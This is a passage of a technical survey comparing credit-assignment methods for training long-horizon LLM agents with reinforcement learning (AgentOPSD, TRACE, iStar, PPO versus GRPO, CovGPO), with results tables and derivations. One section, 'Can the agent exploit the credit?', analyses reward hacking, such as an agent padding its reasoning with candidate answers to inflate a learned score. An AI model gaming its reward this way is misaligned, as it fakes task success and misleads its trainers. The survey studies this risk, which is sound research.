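GRPO would give every turn an advantage of +1.29 if its rollout succeeded or −0.77 if it failed. With the published settings, AgentOPSD can change any turn's advantage by at most 10% and can never change its sign. This limits the harm from bad evidence, but a good turn in a failed rollout still gets a negative advantage. Groups whose rollouts all get the same reward still provide no training signal.

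Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with eight rollouts per task. StepOPSD also scores whole turns but does not maintain a running belief. SDAR adds a separate distillation loss to GRPO.

| Method | ALFWorld, 3B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 3B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75.0% | 81.2% | 63.3% | 72.6% |
| StepOPSD | 73.4% | 88.4% | 66.4% | 78.1% |
| SDAR | 84.4% | 85.9% | 68.0% | 82.8% |
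| AgentOPSD | 84.4% | 89.1% | 69.5% | 79.7% |

AgentOPSD beat GRPO by 6 to 9 points, but its lead over the best other distillation method is small or absent. The paper does not compare it with GiGPO, which reached 90.8% on ALFWorld at the same model size in its original study. A shorter paper with the same short title, *AgentOPSD* (Li, 2026), repeats the ALFWorld results from the August report, so it is not a replication.

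The ablations make it unclear how much of the gain comes from turn-level credit. On ALFWorld with the larger model, replacing the change in belief with the raw evidence lowered success to 82.8%. Ignoring whether the change agreed with the outcome lowered it to 80.5%, and not using the group's success rate as the starting belief lowered it to 78.9%. The last two results are below GRPO's, which is surprising when the advantage changes by at most 10%. Lowering the fading factor from 0.95 to 0.9 also reduced success by 7 points, while raising it to 1.0 reduced success by less than 2. The paper reports no error estimates, and variation between runs could account for much of the difference between these results.

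In a more informative test, Wang and colleagues weakened the scaling until no advantage could change by more than 0.2%, which makes the method practically GRPO. This version still reached 83.6% on ALFWorld. On a set of search questions, the 3-billion-parameter model reached 45.4% with it, compared with 46.7% for full AgentOPSD and 36.4% for the GRPO baseline. Nearly all of the reported gain on search must therefore come from something other than turn-level credit. Much of the difference comes from one question set, Bamboogle, on which the GRPO baseline scored 26.4% and the untrained model 59.7%.

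Computing the evidence requires one additional pass of the model over each rollout and a library of skills for each environment, but no new rollouts or trained weights.

### Why these signals are not values

Suppose a model could act exactly as the policy acts in those rollouts that end in success. Write $C$ for success. With rewards of 0 and 1, Bayes' rule gives

$$\log\frac{p(a\mid s,C)}{p(a\mid s)}=\log\frac{p(C\mid s,a)}{p(C\mid s)}=\log\frac{Q(s,a)}{V(s)}.$$

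This quantity is the ideal version of AgentOPSD's evidence, and of iStar's score if iStar's reward model learned to imitate successful rollouts perfectly. The quantity has the same sign as the advantage $Q-V$ but a different size. Raising the chance of success from 1% to 2% gives a value of +0.69, and so does raising it from 40% to 80%, although the advantages are 0.01 and 0.40 respectively.

AgentOPSD's belief can correct this in principle, because it converts the evidence back into a change in probability. But only the agent's actions change the belief, not what the environment returns. If the agent opens a drawer and finds the egg it needs, its chance of success jumps while the belief stays the same. The action should not get credit for this luck, but because the belief also leaves it out, every later update starts from the wrong value.

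The derivation also assumes that the skill makes the model act as it does in successful rollouts, but the paper's own results cast doubt on this. Giving skills to the untrained 3-billion-parameter model lowered its accuracy on the search questions from 31.7% to 23.9%, and skills helped neither model on WebShop. The derivation further assumes that success is rare, which is no longer true once the agent succeeds on 80% of tasks. Wang and colleagues argue that the evidence still ranks turns correctly, but the ranking is correct only among turns with the same prior chance of success. They describe the belief as "relative support rather than a calibrated success probability".

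A related objection applies to distillation from a separate teacher, which scores each token without seeing how the episode ends (*Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer*, 2026). A large gap between teacher and student means that they would act differently, but the difference may not affect the outcome. *Teacher-Student Gaps Are Not Enough* (2026) therefore strengthens the teacher's influence at a turn only if the teacher's action there improves the student's final result.

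TRACE measures a frozen model's probability of the correct answer, which is at best the value of answering immediately, whereas the value of a state depends on what the agent will do next. Suppose a search returns a link to the right document without mentioning the answer. The agent's chance of success may rise from 20% to 80% while the frozen model's probability of the answer hardly changes. The three-step average partly compensates for this. As training continues, the agent also differs more and more from the frozen model, and may be better at using what it has found.

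The method also needs a short reference answer with essentially one correct wording, which Tao and colleagues name as its main limitation. A coding task may have many correct patches, and a good search for the cause of a bug may not make the reference patch more likely.

### Can the agent exploit the credit?

A policy trained on a learned reward may find responses that score well without solving the task. Two features of iStar work against this. The reward model keeps learning from new outcomes, and it scores each action relative to the latest policy, so a behavior stops earning a bonus once the policy has adopted it. Liu and colleagues say that combining the two advantages ties credit to final success and prevents "speculative reward exploitation", but the sum can still be positive for a turn in a failed rollout. In their training curves, turn scores rise first and task rewards follow. This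 is evidence against serious exploitation on WebShop and Sokoban, but they did not test for it directly. The evidence is weaker on SOTOPIA, where a language model rates success.

TRACE's frozen model cannot adapt if the agent learns to exploit it. The transcript it reads includes the agent's own text, so an agent could raise the answer's probability by listing many candidate answers in its reasoning or search query. Cancellation between steps would not prevent this, because the last state would also score higher. Tao and colleagues did not test this either. The drop in accuracy at high weights could mean that the agent was raising the signal instead of answering correctly, but noise in the credit would have the same effect.

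### Checks against actual outcomes

None of the three papers tests its credits directly by comparing them with resampled continuations. Tao and colleagues come closest. They added up the credits in each of 830 rollouts, which contained 3,742 tool calls in total, and found that the sums had a correlation of 0.71 with success. But the one-step credits in a rollout add up to the last value minus the first, so the correlation tests only whether the finished transcript makes the answer likely. It would be the same if each rollout's total were divided among its calls at random.

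Tao and colleagues also print five successful and five failed rollouts with the credit for each call. In one failure, the question asks how many of three women share a surname, and the correct answer is 2. The agent searches an incomplete page for "Bush", finds no match and later answers 0. The search gets a credit of −4.05, which they attribute to the agent's false conclusion. But the frozen model had read only the search result when the score fell, so a conclusion the agent had not yet drawn could not have caused the drop. The agent's chance of success may have fallen at that point, but showing this would require comparing continuations from before and after the search.

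Two related methods use the change in answer probability to decide where to collect more rollouts. When a turn makes the answer less likely, *TreeHCA* (2026) returns to the history before that turn and samples alternatives to it. *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026) expands the search states that raised the answer's probability most. The outcomes of these extra rollouts could also be used to check whether the change in probability was a good guide to which turns mattered.

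A direct check would be practical for TRACE. Its searches during training run over a fixed collection of documents, so restoring the text nearly restores the state. By the earlier calculation, measuring the change in success rate over one call to within 0.1 takes 50 continuations from each of two states, before and after the call. Testing 100 calls would take 10,000 continuations, about as many rollouts as TRACE collects in 20 training batches.

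## Do critics or group baselines train better long-horizon agents?

Critics tend to train better agents than group baselines when each update uses few rollouts, but the gap narrows as the batch grows. The most careful evidence comes from *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, in which Wei and colleagues compared PPO and GRPO under the same policy objective in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. The developers of two coding and terminal agents also chose PPO in 2026, but their evidence is much less controlled.

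### Why the batch size matters

A group baseline gives a noisy gradient that points in the right direction on average. A critic can reduce the noise, but bootstrapping from its inaccurate estimates can change the average direction. Wei and colleagues consider only the gradient's direction, because common optimizers make the size of an update nearly independent of the gradient's length.

They describe each method with two numbers. The alignment $c$ is the cosine of the angle between the method's average gradient and the true gradient $g$, and equals 1 when both point the same way. The noise scale $\nu$ is the variance of one rollout's gradient estimate, divided by the squared length of the average gradient. Averaging over $B$ rollouts divides the variance by $B$, so the expected cosine between a batch's gradient and the true one is about

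$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}.$$

Quadrupling the batch doubles the cosine when $B$ is far below $\nu$. Once $B$ is far above $\nu$, the cosine approaches $c$, so adding rollouts barely increases it.

GRPO without division by the standard deviation has an alignment of 1, because including a rollout's own reward in the group mean shortens the gradient without changing its direction. Suppose its noise scale is 4,000, and a critic reduces this to 2,000 but lowers the alignment to 0.9.

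| Rollouts per update | Expected cosine, GRPO | Expected cosine, PPO |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| 2,048 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| 16,384 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

The two methods are equally good at

$$B^*=\frac{\nu_{\text{GRPO}}-r\,\nu_{\text{PPO}}}{r-1},\qquad r=\Big(\frac{c_{\text{GRPO}}}{c_{\text{PPO}}}\Big)^2.$$

Here $r$ is 1.23, so $B^*$ is about 6,500 rollouts. Doubling both noise scales would double $B^*$, and relying less on the critic's predictions would also raise it. With an alignment of 0.97 and a noise scale of 3,000, PPO would stay ahead up to about 12,900 rollouts.

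### How the horizon enters

Wei and colleagues turn their upper bound on the variance of the simplest estimator, described earlier, into a bound on its noise scale:

$$\nu\le\frac{CH}{\lVert g\rVert^2}-1.$$

As before, $H$ is the number of actions and $C$ bounds the average squared length of $u_t$. Given the history, $u_t$ averages zero, so the $u_t$ of different actions are uncorrelated and the squared length of their sum averages at most $CH$. Multiplying by a reward of at most 1 cannot increase this. Dividing by $\lVert g\rVert^2$ and subtracting 1 for the squared mean gives the result.

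If the true gradient keeps its strength as tasks get longer, this limit grows in proportion to the horizon. The proposition does not cover GRPO's group mean or PPO's bootstrapped advantages.

They therefore measured GRPO's noise scale in two simulated control tasks. In Pendulum, the agent swings up a pole with a single motor. In HalfCheetah, it controls six joints of a running figure.

| Actions per episode | GRPO's noise scale, Pendulum | GRPO's noise scale, HalfCheetah |
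|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13 | 144 |
| 25 | 447 | 1,949 |
| 200 | 533 | 4,032 |

The noise scale rises with the horizon, but not in proportion. Going from 5 to 25 actions multiplies it by 34 in Pendulum and 14 in HalfCheetah, while going from 25 to 200 at most doubles it. The Pendulum figures come from policies trained with different batch sizes. The proposition fits the plain estimator better. In HalfCheetah, that estimator's variance stayed close to 2% of $CH$ at all three horizons, so it grew roughly in proportion to $H$.

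### What happened in training

Wei and colleagues trained agents on the two control tasks, math problems and terminal tasks. For math, they used a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, 10,000 problems and three training seeds. For terminal tasks, they used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, about 14,100 tasks and a single seed. The terminal agent runs shell commands for up to 64 turns, and hidden tests grade the result. GRPO used groups of 16 rollouts, or fewer in the smallest batches, while PPO used one rollout per task.

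PPO's $\lambda$ varied with the length of the rollout:

$$\lambda=1-\frac{1}{\alpha H}.$$

With $\alpha=0.1$, the advantage of the first action in a long rollout depends almost entirely on the critic's later predictions. The observed final return gets about 14% of the weight at $\alpha=0.5$ and 51% at $\alpha=1.5$. The language-model critics predict a value at every token, so these experiments do not test the turn-level critics described earlier.

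The table gives average test scores in percent, over five benchmarks for math and two for terminal tasks.

| Task | Rollouts per update | GRPO | PPO, $\alpha=0.1$ | PPO, $\alpha=0.5$ | PPO, $\alpha=1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Math | 16 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
| Math | 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Math | 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| Math | 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
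| Math | 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Terminal | 128 | 29.1 | not run | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| Terminal | 512 | 32.9 | not run | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| Terminal | 2,048 | 38.9 | not run | 39.1 | 38.5 |

In both settings, PPO outperforms GRPO with small batches, but GRPO catches up when batches are large. GRPO clearly overtakes only the version of PPO that relies most on bootstrapping.

The terminal results are less certain than the math results because their error estimates cover only repeated testing of one trained model. At 512 rollouts per update, PPO with $\alpha=1.5$ led GRPO by 5.9 points on the test benchmarks but by only 0.8 on 500 held-out training-style tasks. On math, GRPO gained nothing from going beyond 1,024 rollouts, so the methods may have tied at large batches because both had reached the limit of what this model can learn in 400 steps.

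The control tasks cover more horizons, with five seeds each. This table shows the batch size at and above which GRPO beat PPO or tied with it. A tie is a difference of at most twice its standard error.

| Task | Actions | Against PPO, $\alpha=0.1$ | Against PPO, $\alpha=0.5$ | Against PPO, $\alpha=1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 5 | leads from 4 | leads from 4 | leads from 4 |
| Pendulum | 25 | leads from 256 | leads from 1,024 | leads from 1,024 |
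| Pendulum | 200 | leads from 65,536 | ties at 65,536 | ties at 65,536 |
| HalfCheetah | 5 | leads from 16 | leads from 16 | leads from 16 |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | leads from 4,096 | ties at 16,384 | still behind at 16,384 |
| HalfCheetah | 200 | ties from 256 | still behind at 65,536 | still behind at 65,536 |

GRPO generally takes longer to catch up with PPO on longer episodes and on the more complex task. The evidence that terminal tasks need larger batches than math is weaker. GRPO caught up with PPO ($\alpha=0.5$) between 256 and 1,024 rollouts on math and between 512 and 2,048 on terminal tasks. These ranges overlap, and the two settings also differ in model and training data.

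The critic helped even without bootstrapping. In the control tasks, PPO with $\lambda=1$, which uses the critic only as a baseline for each state, scored within 0.004 of PPO with $\alpha=1.5$ on a scale from 0 to 1. This fits the earlier analysis, in which the group baseline is weaker at later turns because using the wrong value for the state adds noise.

Direct measurements of the gradient mostly agree with the theory. In HalfCheetah, every PPO version had lower alignment than GRPO after the start of training, and PPO had the lower noise scale in 66 of 90 comparisons. Wei and colleagues made these measurements only in the control tasks. They caution that stale samples, token averaging and the optimizer weaken the link between gradient direction and progress in language-model training.

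### Rollouts and GPU-hours

Comparing the methods at equal batch sizes ignores the compute needed to train a critic. Wei and colleagues estimated the H100 GPU-hours each run needed to generate rollouts, update the policy, update the critic and copy new weights to the machines that generate rollouts. In the terminal runs, generating rollouts took about 80% of GRPO's estimated total.

PPO with $\alpha=0.5$ and 128 rollouts per update scored about as well as GRPO with 512, and used 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. At 2,048 rollouts per update, GRPO matched the scores of both PPO versions with 18% to 29% less compute. If compute is roughly proportional to batch size, a critic therefore reduces total compute when it cuts the number of rollouts by more than that percentage.

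These estimates leave out pretraining the critic, which took about 50 GPU-hours for the terminal agent. Including it raises PPO's total in the small-batch comparison to 141 GPU-hours, still less than half of GRPO's 342. The pretraining also used 16,000 rollouts from the initial model. A full run with 128 rollouts per update collects 25,600, so the two methods did not learn from the same number of rollouts at that batch size. The estimates also omit CPU time for the agent's sandboxes, which would add most to the runs with large batches.

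### A trial of GRPO on a 122-billion-parameter agent

In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a much larger terminal agent, also called T1, which has 122 billion parameters and uses about 10 billion of them for each token. It can make more than 300 tool calls per task. Before choosing PPO, they tried GRPO with the same tasks, reward, device budget and harness (the software that connects a model to its tools). The reward was the number of checks a solution passed, divided by 20.

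GRPO's training reward fluctuated without a trend. On the 89 held-out tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, the GRPO model solved 46 (51.7%) after both 10 and 20 steps. PPO's average training reward rose from 0.25 to about 0.345 over the first 50 steps. The PPO model started at 49.4% on the held-out tasks and reached 56.2% after 10 steps. It stayed between 55.1% and 57.3% from step 20 to step 60, then peaked at 64.0% at step 110.

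Yang and colleagues give three reasons for GRPO's poor result:

- A group whose rollouts all earn the same reward contributes no gradient, and they consider such groups common on hard tasks.
- Repeated attempts leave room for fewer tasks. With 512 rollouts, PPO can cover 512 tasks, while groups of eight would cover 64.
- A group is complete only when its slowest rollout finishes. PPO can start 560 rollouts, use the first 512 to finish and cancel the rest.

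The trial does not test these reasons separately. Identical rewards should be less common with a graded reward than with pass or fail, but they remain possible because the median task has only four checks. They acknowledge that the slow rollouts they cancel tend to come from the hardest tasks, so the agent gets less practice on those tasks.

The early comparison uses the same tasks, reward and hardware for PPO and GRPO, but the difference after 10 steps is only four tasks out of 89, and repeated tests of one model varied by about three tasks. PPO's largest gains came after step 60, while the GRPO results stop at step 20. PPO also had a head start, because its critic had already trained for one pass over 14,601 other tasks.

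Choosing PPO was not enough by itself. An earlier PPO run with an untrained critic, a pass-or-fail reward, different tasks and a weaker starting model raised success only from 43.8% to 47.2%, less than supervised training alone had achieved. The two PPO runs differ in too many ways to identify the cause by comparing them.

The successful run set both $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ to 1, so the critic supplied only a baseline for each state, as in CAPO.

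### A critic that sees the test results

*KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (KwaiKAT Team, July 2026) also gives three reasons for using PPO, here to train a coding agent that works in real software repositories. First, harnesses often split one attempt into several training samples, for example when the agent summarizes its history or hands work to a sub-agent. These samples have different prefixes, which makes a group baseline hard to define consistently. Second, a critic can use information the agent never sees, such as test outcomes. Third, GAE lets the trainer penalize a bad tool call without penalizing the whole attempt equally.

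The report gives these as reasons for its design, and its rising reward curve for PPO does not show how GRPO would have performed. Its first argument also overstates the problem of split samples, because broadcasting, described earlier, can give all of an attempt's samples the same valid group advantage.

A more serious issue is the information given to the critic, which, according to the KwaiKAT Team, may include the final reward, test outcomes, differences between patches and later turns. All of these depend on the agent's actions, but a valid baseline must not depend on anything the evaluated action influences. If the critic sees the final reward and learns to predict it perfectly, the return minus the prediction is zero at every turn, so the advantages have no variance but also give the agent nothing to learn from.

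A critic that uses this information only partly can distort credit instead. Suppose a coding agent usually finds the bug if it runs a failing test first. If the critic's input includes the later turns in which the agent found the bug, the baseline for running the test already includes that progress, so the action loses credit for the progress it caused.

Wei and colleagues avoided this problem by giving their critics extra information only if the action being evaluated could not influence it. The language-model critics saw a reference solution or the grading tests, and the critics in the control tasks saw the reward collected before the current action. The extra information made the math critic much more accurate, explaining 97% of the variance in returns at the last token, compared with 53% without it. But the better critic hardly improved the policy, as accuracy on the five benchmarks differed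 by at most 0.3 points.

Group baselines have also worked for fairly large agents. In the TRACE experiments described earlier, GRPO alone greatly improved a 30-billion-parameter search agent. Those experiments did not include PPO, so they don't show whether a critic would have done better or worse.

### When every rollout fails

In an all-failed group, every rollout earns zero reward. GRPO gets no signal from such a group, as with any group whose rewards are identical. GiGPO gets none either, because all the returns it compares are zero.

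Long tasks make this more likely. Suppose a task requires ten correct actions in a row, and the agent chooses correctly half the time at each step. A rollout succeeds with probability $0.5^{10}=1/1{,}024$, so with groups of eight, the trainer must collect about 128 groups on average to get one success.

When every rollout in a group fails, a critic still gives nonzero advantages if it predicted some chance of success. On tasks the agent never solves, however, an accurate critic learns to predict zero, so its advantages become zero too. Both methods then need better exploration, easier tasks or a reward for partial progress, such as T1's count of passed checks.

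In July 2026, Yang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, proposed a remedy that keeps the group baseline. Their method, Coverage-conditioned Group Policy Optimization (CovGPO), computes for each failed rollout the fraction $P_i$ of turns that led to an observation new to that rollout. If every reward in the group is zero and the fractions differ enough, the advantage is

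$$\hat A_i=0.3\,\frac{P_i-\operatorname{mean}(P)}{\operatorname{std}(P)}.$$

All other groups keep their usual advantages. If four failed rollouts have fractions of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, their advantages are −0.42, 0, 0 and +0.42. Training then discourages the rollout that kept returning to the same observations and encourages the one that explored most. Unlike a baseline, this method changes the objective, because it rewards exploration even when exploring doesn't bring the agent closer to success.

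The table gives success rates with Qwen2.5 models and groups of eight.

| Model | Method | ALFWorld | ALFWorld with CovGPO | WebShop | WebShop with CovGPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | GRPO | 72.8% | 74.5% | 56.8% | 60.9% |
| 1.5B | GiGPO | 86.7% | 92.2% | 65.0% | 72.4% |
| 1.5B | HGPO | 92.8% | 95.7% | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| 7B | GRPO | 77.6% | 79.7% | 66.1% | 68.2% |
| 7B | GiGPO | 90.8% | 92.5% | 72.8% | 76.2% |
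| 7B | HGPO | 95.4% | 95.7% | 78.5% | 79.7% |

CovGPO scores higher in every pair, but the scores without it match those in the earlier papers on these methods, so some of the gain may come from newer software. Newer runs of plain GiGPO with the smaller model have reached 89% to 91% on ALFWorld, which leaves a gain of only 1 to 3 points there.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether the content of the signal matters. With the smaller model and GiGPO on ALFWorld, replacing the coverage scores with random numbers gave 83.6%, and shuffling them between rollouts gave 78.1%. Both are below plain GiGPO, so breaking ties arbitrarily lowers performance. Using coverage in every group, including those with successes, lowered GRPO's result to 68.3%. The choice of 0.3 as the weight also matters. A weight of 0.1 gave 94.5% in one run, while 0.5 gave 78.3%, well below plain GiGPO.

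Coverage does not measure how close a rollout came to success. In a test of 246 pairs of failed rollouts, each rollout resumed for 25 more turns. Among the rollouts with higher coverage, 11 (4.47%) then succeeded, compared with 8 (3.25%) of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The method probably helps by making the agent repeat useless actions less often, which gives later rollouts a better chance of success.

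### Why the studies disagree

No single factor explains the conflicting results. Most ALFWorld and WebShop experiments use 128 rollouts per update. That is the smallest batch Wei and colleagues tried for terminal agents, and their results would predict an advantage for PPO at that size. In the GiGPO paper, however, PPO does worse than GRPO on ALFWorld with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and better with a 7-billion-parameter one. A larger model may make a better critic, but that PPO baseline also never compared the values of successive turns. Wei and colleagues did not test the effect of model size, since they used only one starting model per setting.

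The critic's starting point also differs between studies. In *T1*, an untrained critic began with an explained variance of −33.6. Explained variance is 1 for perfect predictions and negative when subtracting the predictions from the returns increases their variance, in this case to about 35 times its original value. The untrained critic's explained variance was below zero for 30 of the 58 recorded steps, while that of the pretrained critic in the successful run never fell below zero and settled between 0.71 and 0.86. A short comparison with an untrained critic therefore mostly measures how quickly the critic learns.

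Tuning the critic further does not always help the agent. With a 27-billion-parameter model, Yang and colleagues raised the critic's learning rate from 10 to 20 times the policy's. This lifted the explained variance from −39 to +0.11, but the agent's reward stayed flat. They concluded that the tasks and rewards needed work, because a critic can't reveal partial progress that the reward doesn't measure.

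Studies disagree partly because they use different versions of the group method. Wei and colleagues dropped groups in which every rollout had the same reward and did not replace them. At 128 rollouts per update, GRPO started with only eight groups, so an update may have depended on very few tasks. Yang and colleagues also report results for DAPO, which samples new rollouts until the rewards in a group differ. With the smaller model, DAPO reached 84.9% on ALFWorld, compared with 72.8% for GRPO and 54.4% for PPO. But DAPO uses additional rollouts to do this, so the methods did not train on the same amount of experience.

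A larger group gives a more precise mean and is less likely to contain only failures, but it leaves fewer tasks in the batch. In the math and HalfCheetah measurements by Wei and colleagues, groups of 16 came within 0.02 of the best group size's cosine at every batch size. A poor choice of group size therefore seems unlikely to explain GRPO's deficit there, although they did not check this for terminal agents. The description of the T1 trial gives no group size, which makes its GRPO result harder to interpret.

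The studies also cover very different horizons. WebShop rollouts in the CAPO experiments averaged about five turns, while the terminal agents trained by Wei and colleagues averaged 26 to 30. Over more turns, the value of the state has more chances to diverge from the group mean. Turn-PPO's larger lead in Sokoban than in WebShop suggests that the kind of task matters too.

Whether a critic looks worthwhile also depends on what a study holds equal. With equal numbers of updates and 2,048 rollouts in each, PPO and GRPO tied on terminal tasks, but GRPO needed fewer GPU-hours. In T1's production run, about half of the hardware generated rollouts and the rest trained the policy and critic. Each step needed about 16 minutes of generation and 41 minutes of training. A full-size critic takes up a much larger share of compute there than in a system that spends 80% of its GPU time on generation. If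 each rollout also requires paid tools or slow sandboxes, saving rollouts becomes more valuable, which favors using a critic.

Faults in the training system can also make a working algorithm look unstable. The KwaiKAT Team initially blamed its RL algorithm for crashes and slow learning in an earlier version of its agent. An audit then found that about 16% of rollouts contained at least one failure caused by the sandbox. Fixing these problems reduced the error rate below 2% and made training collapses about ten times rarer.
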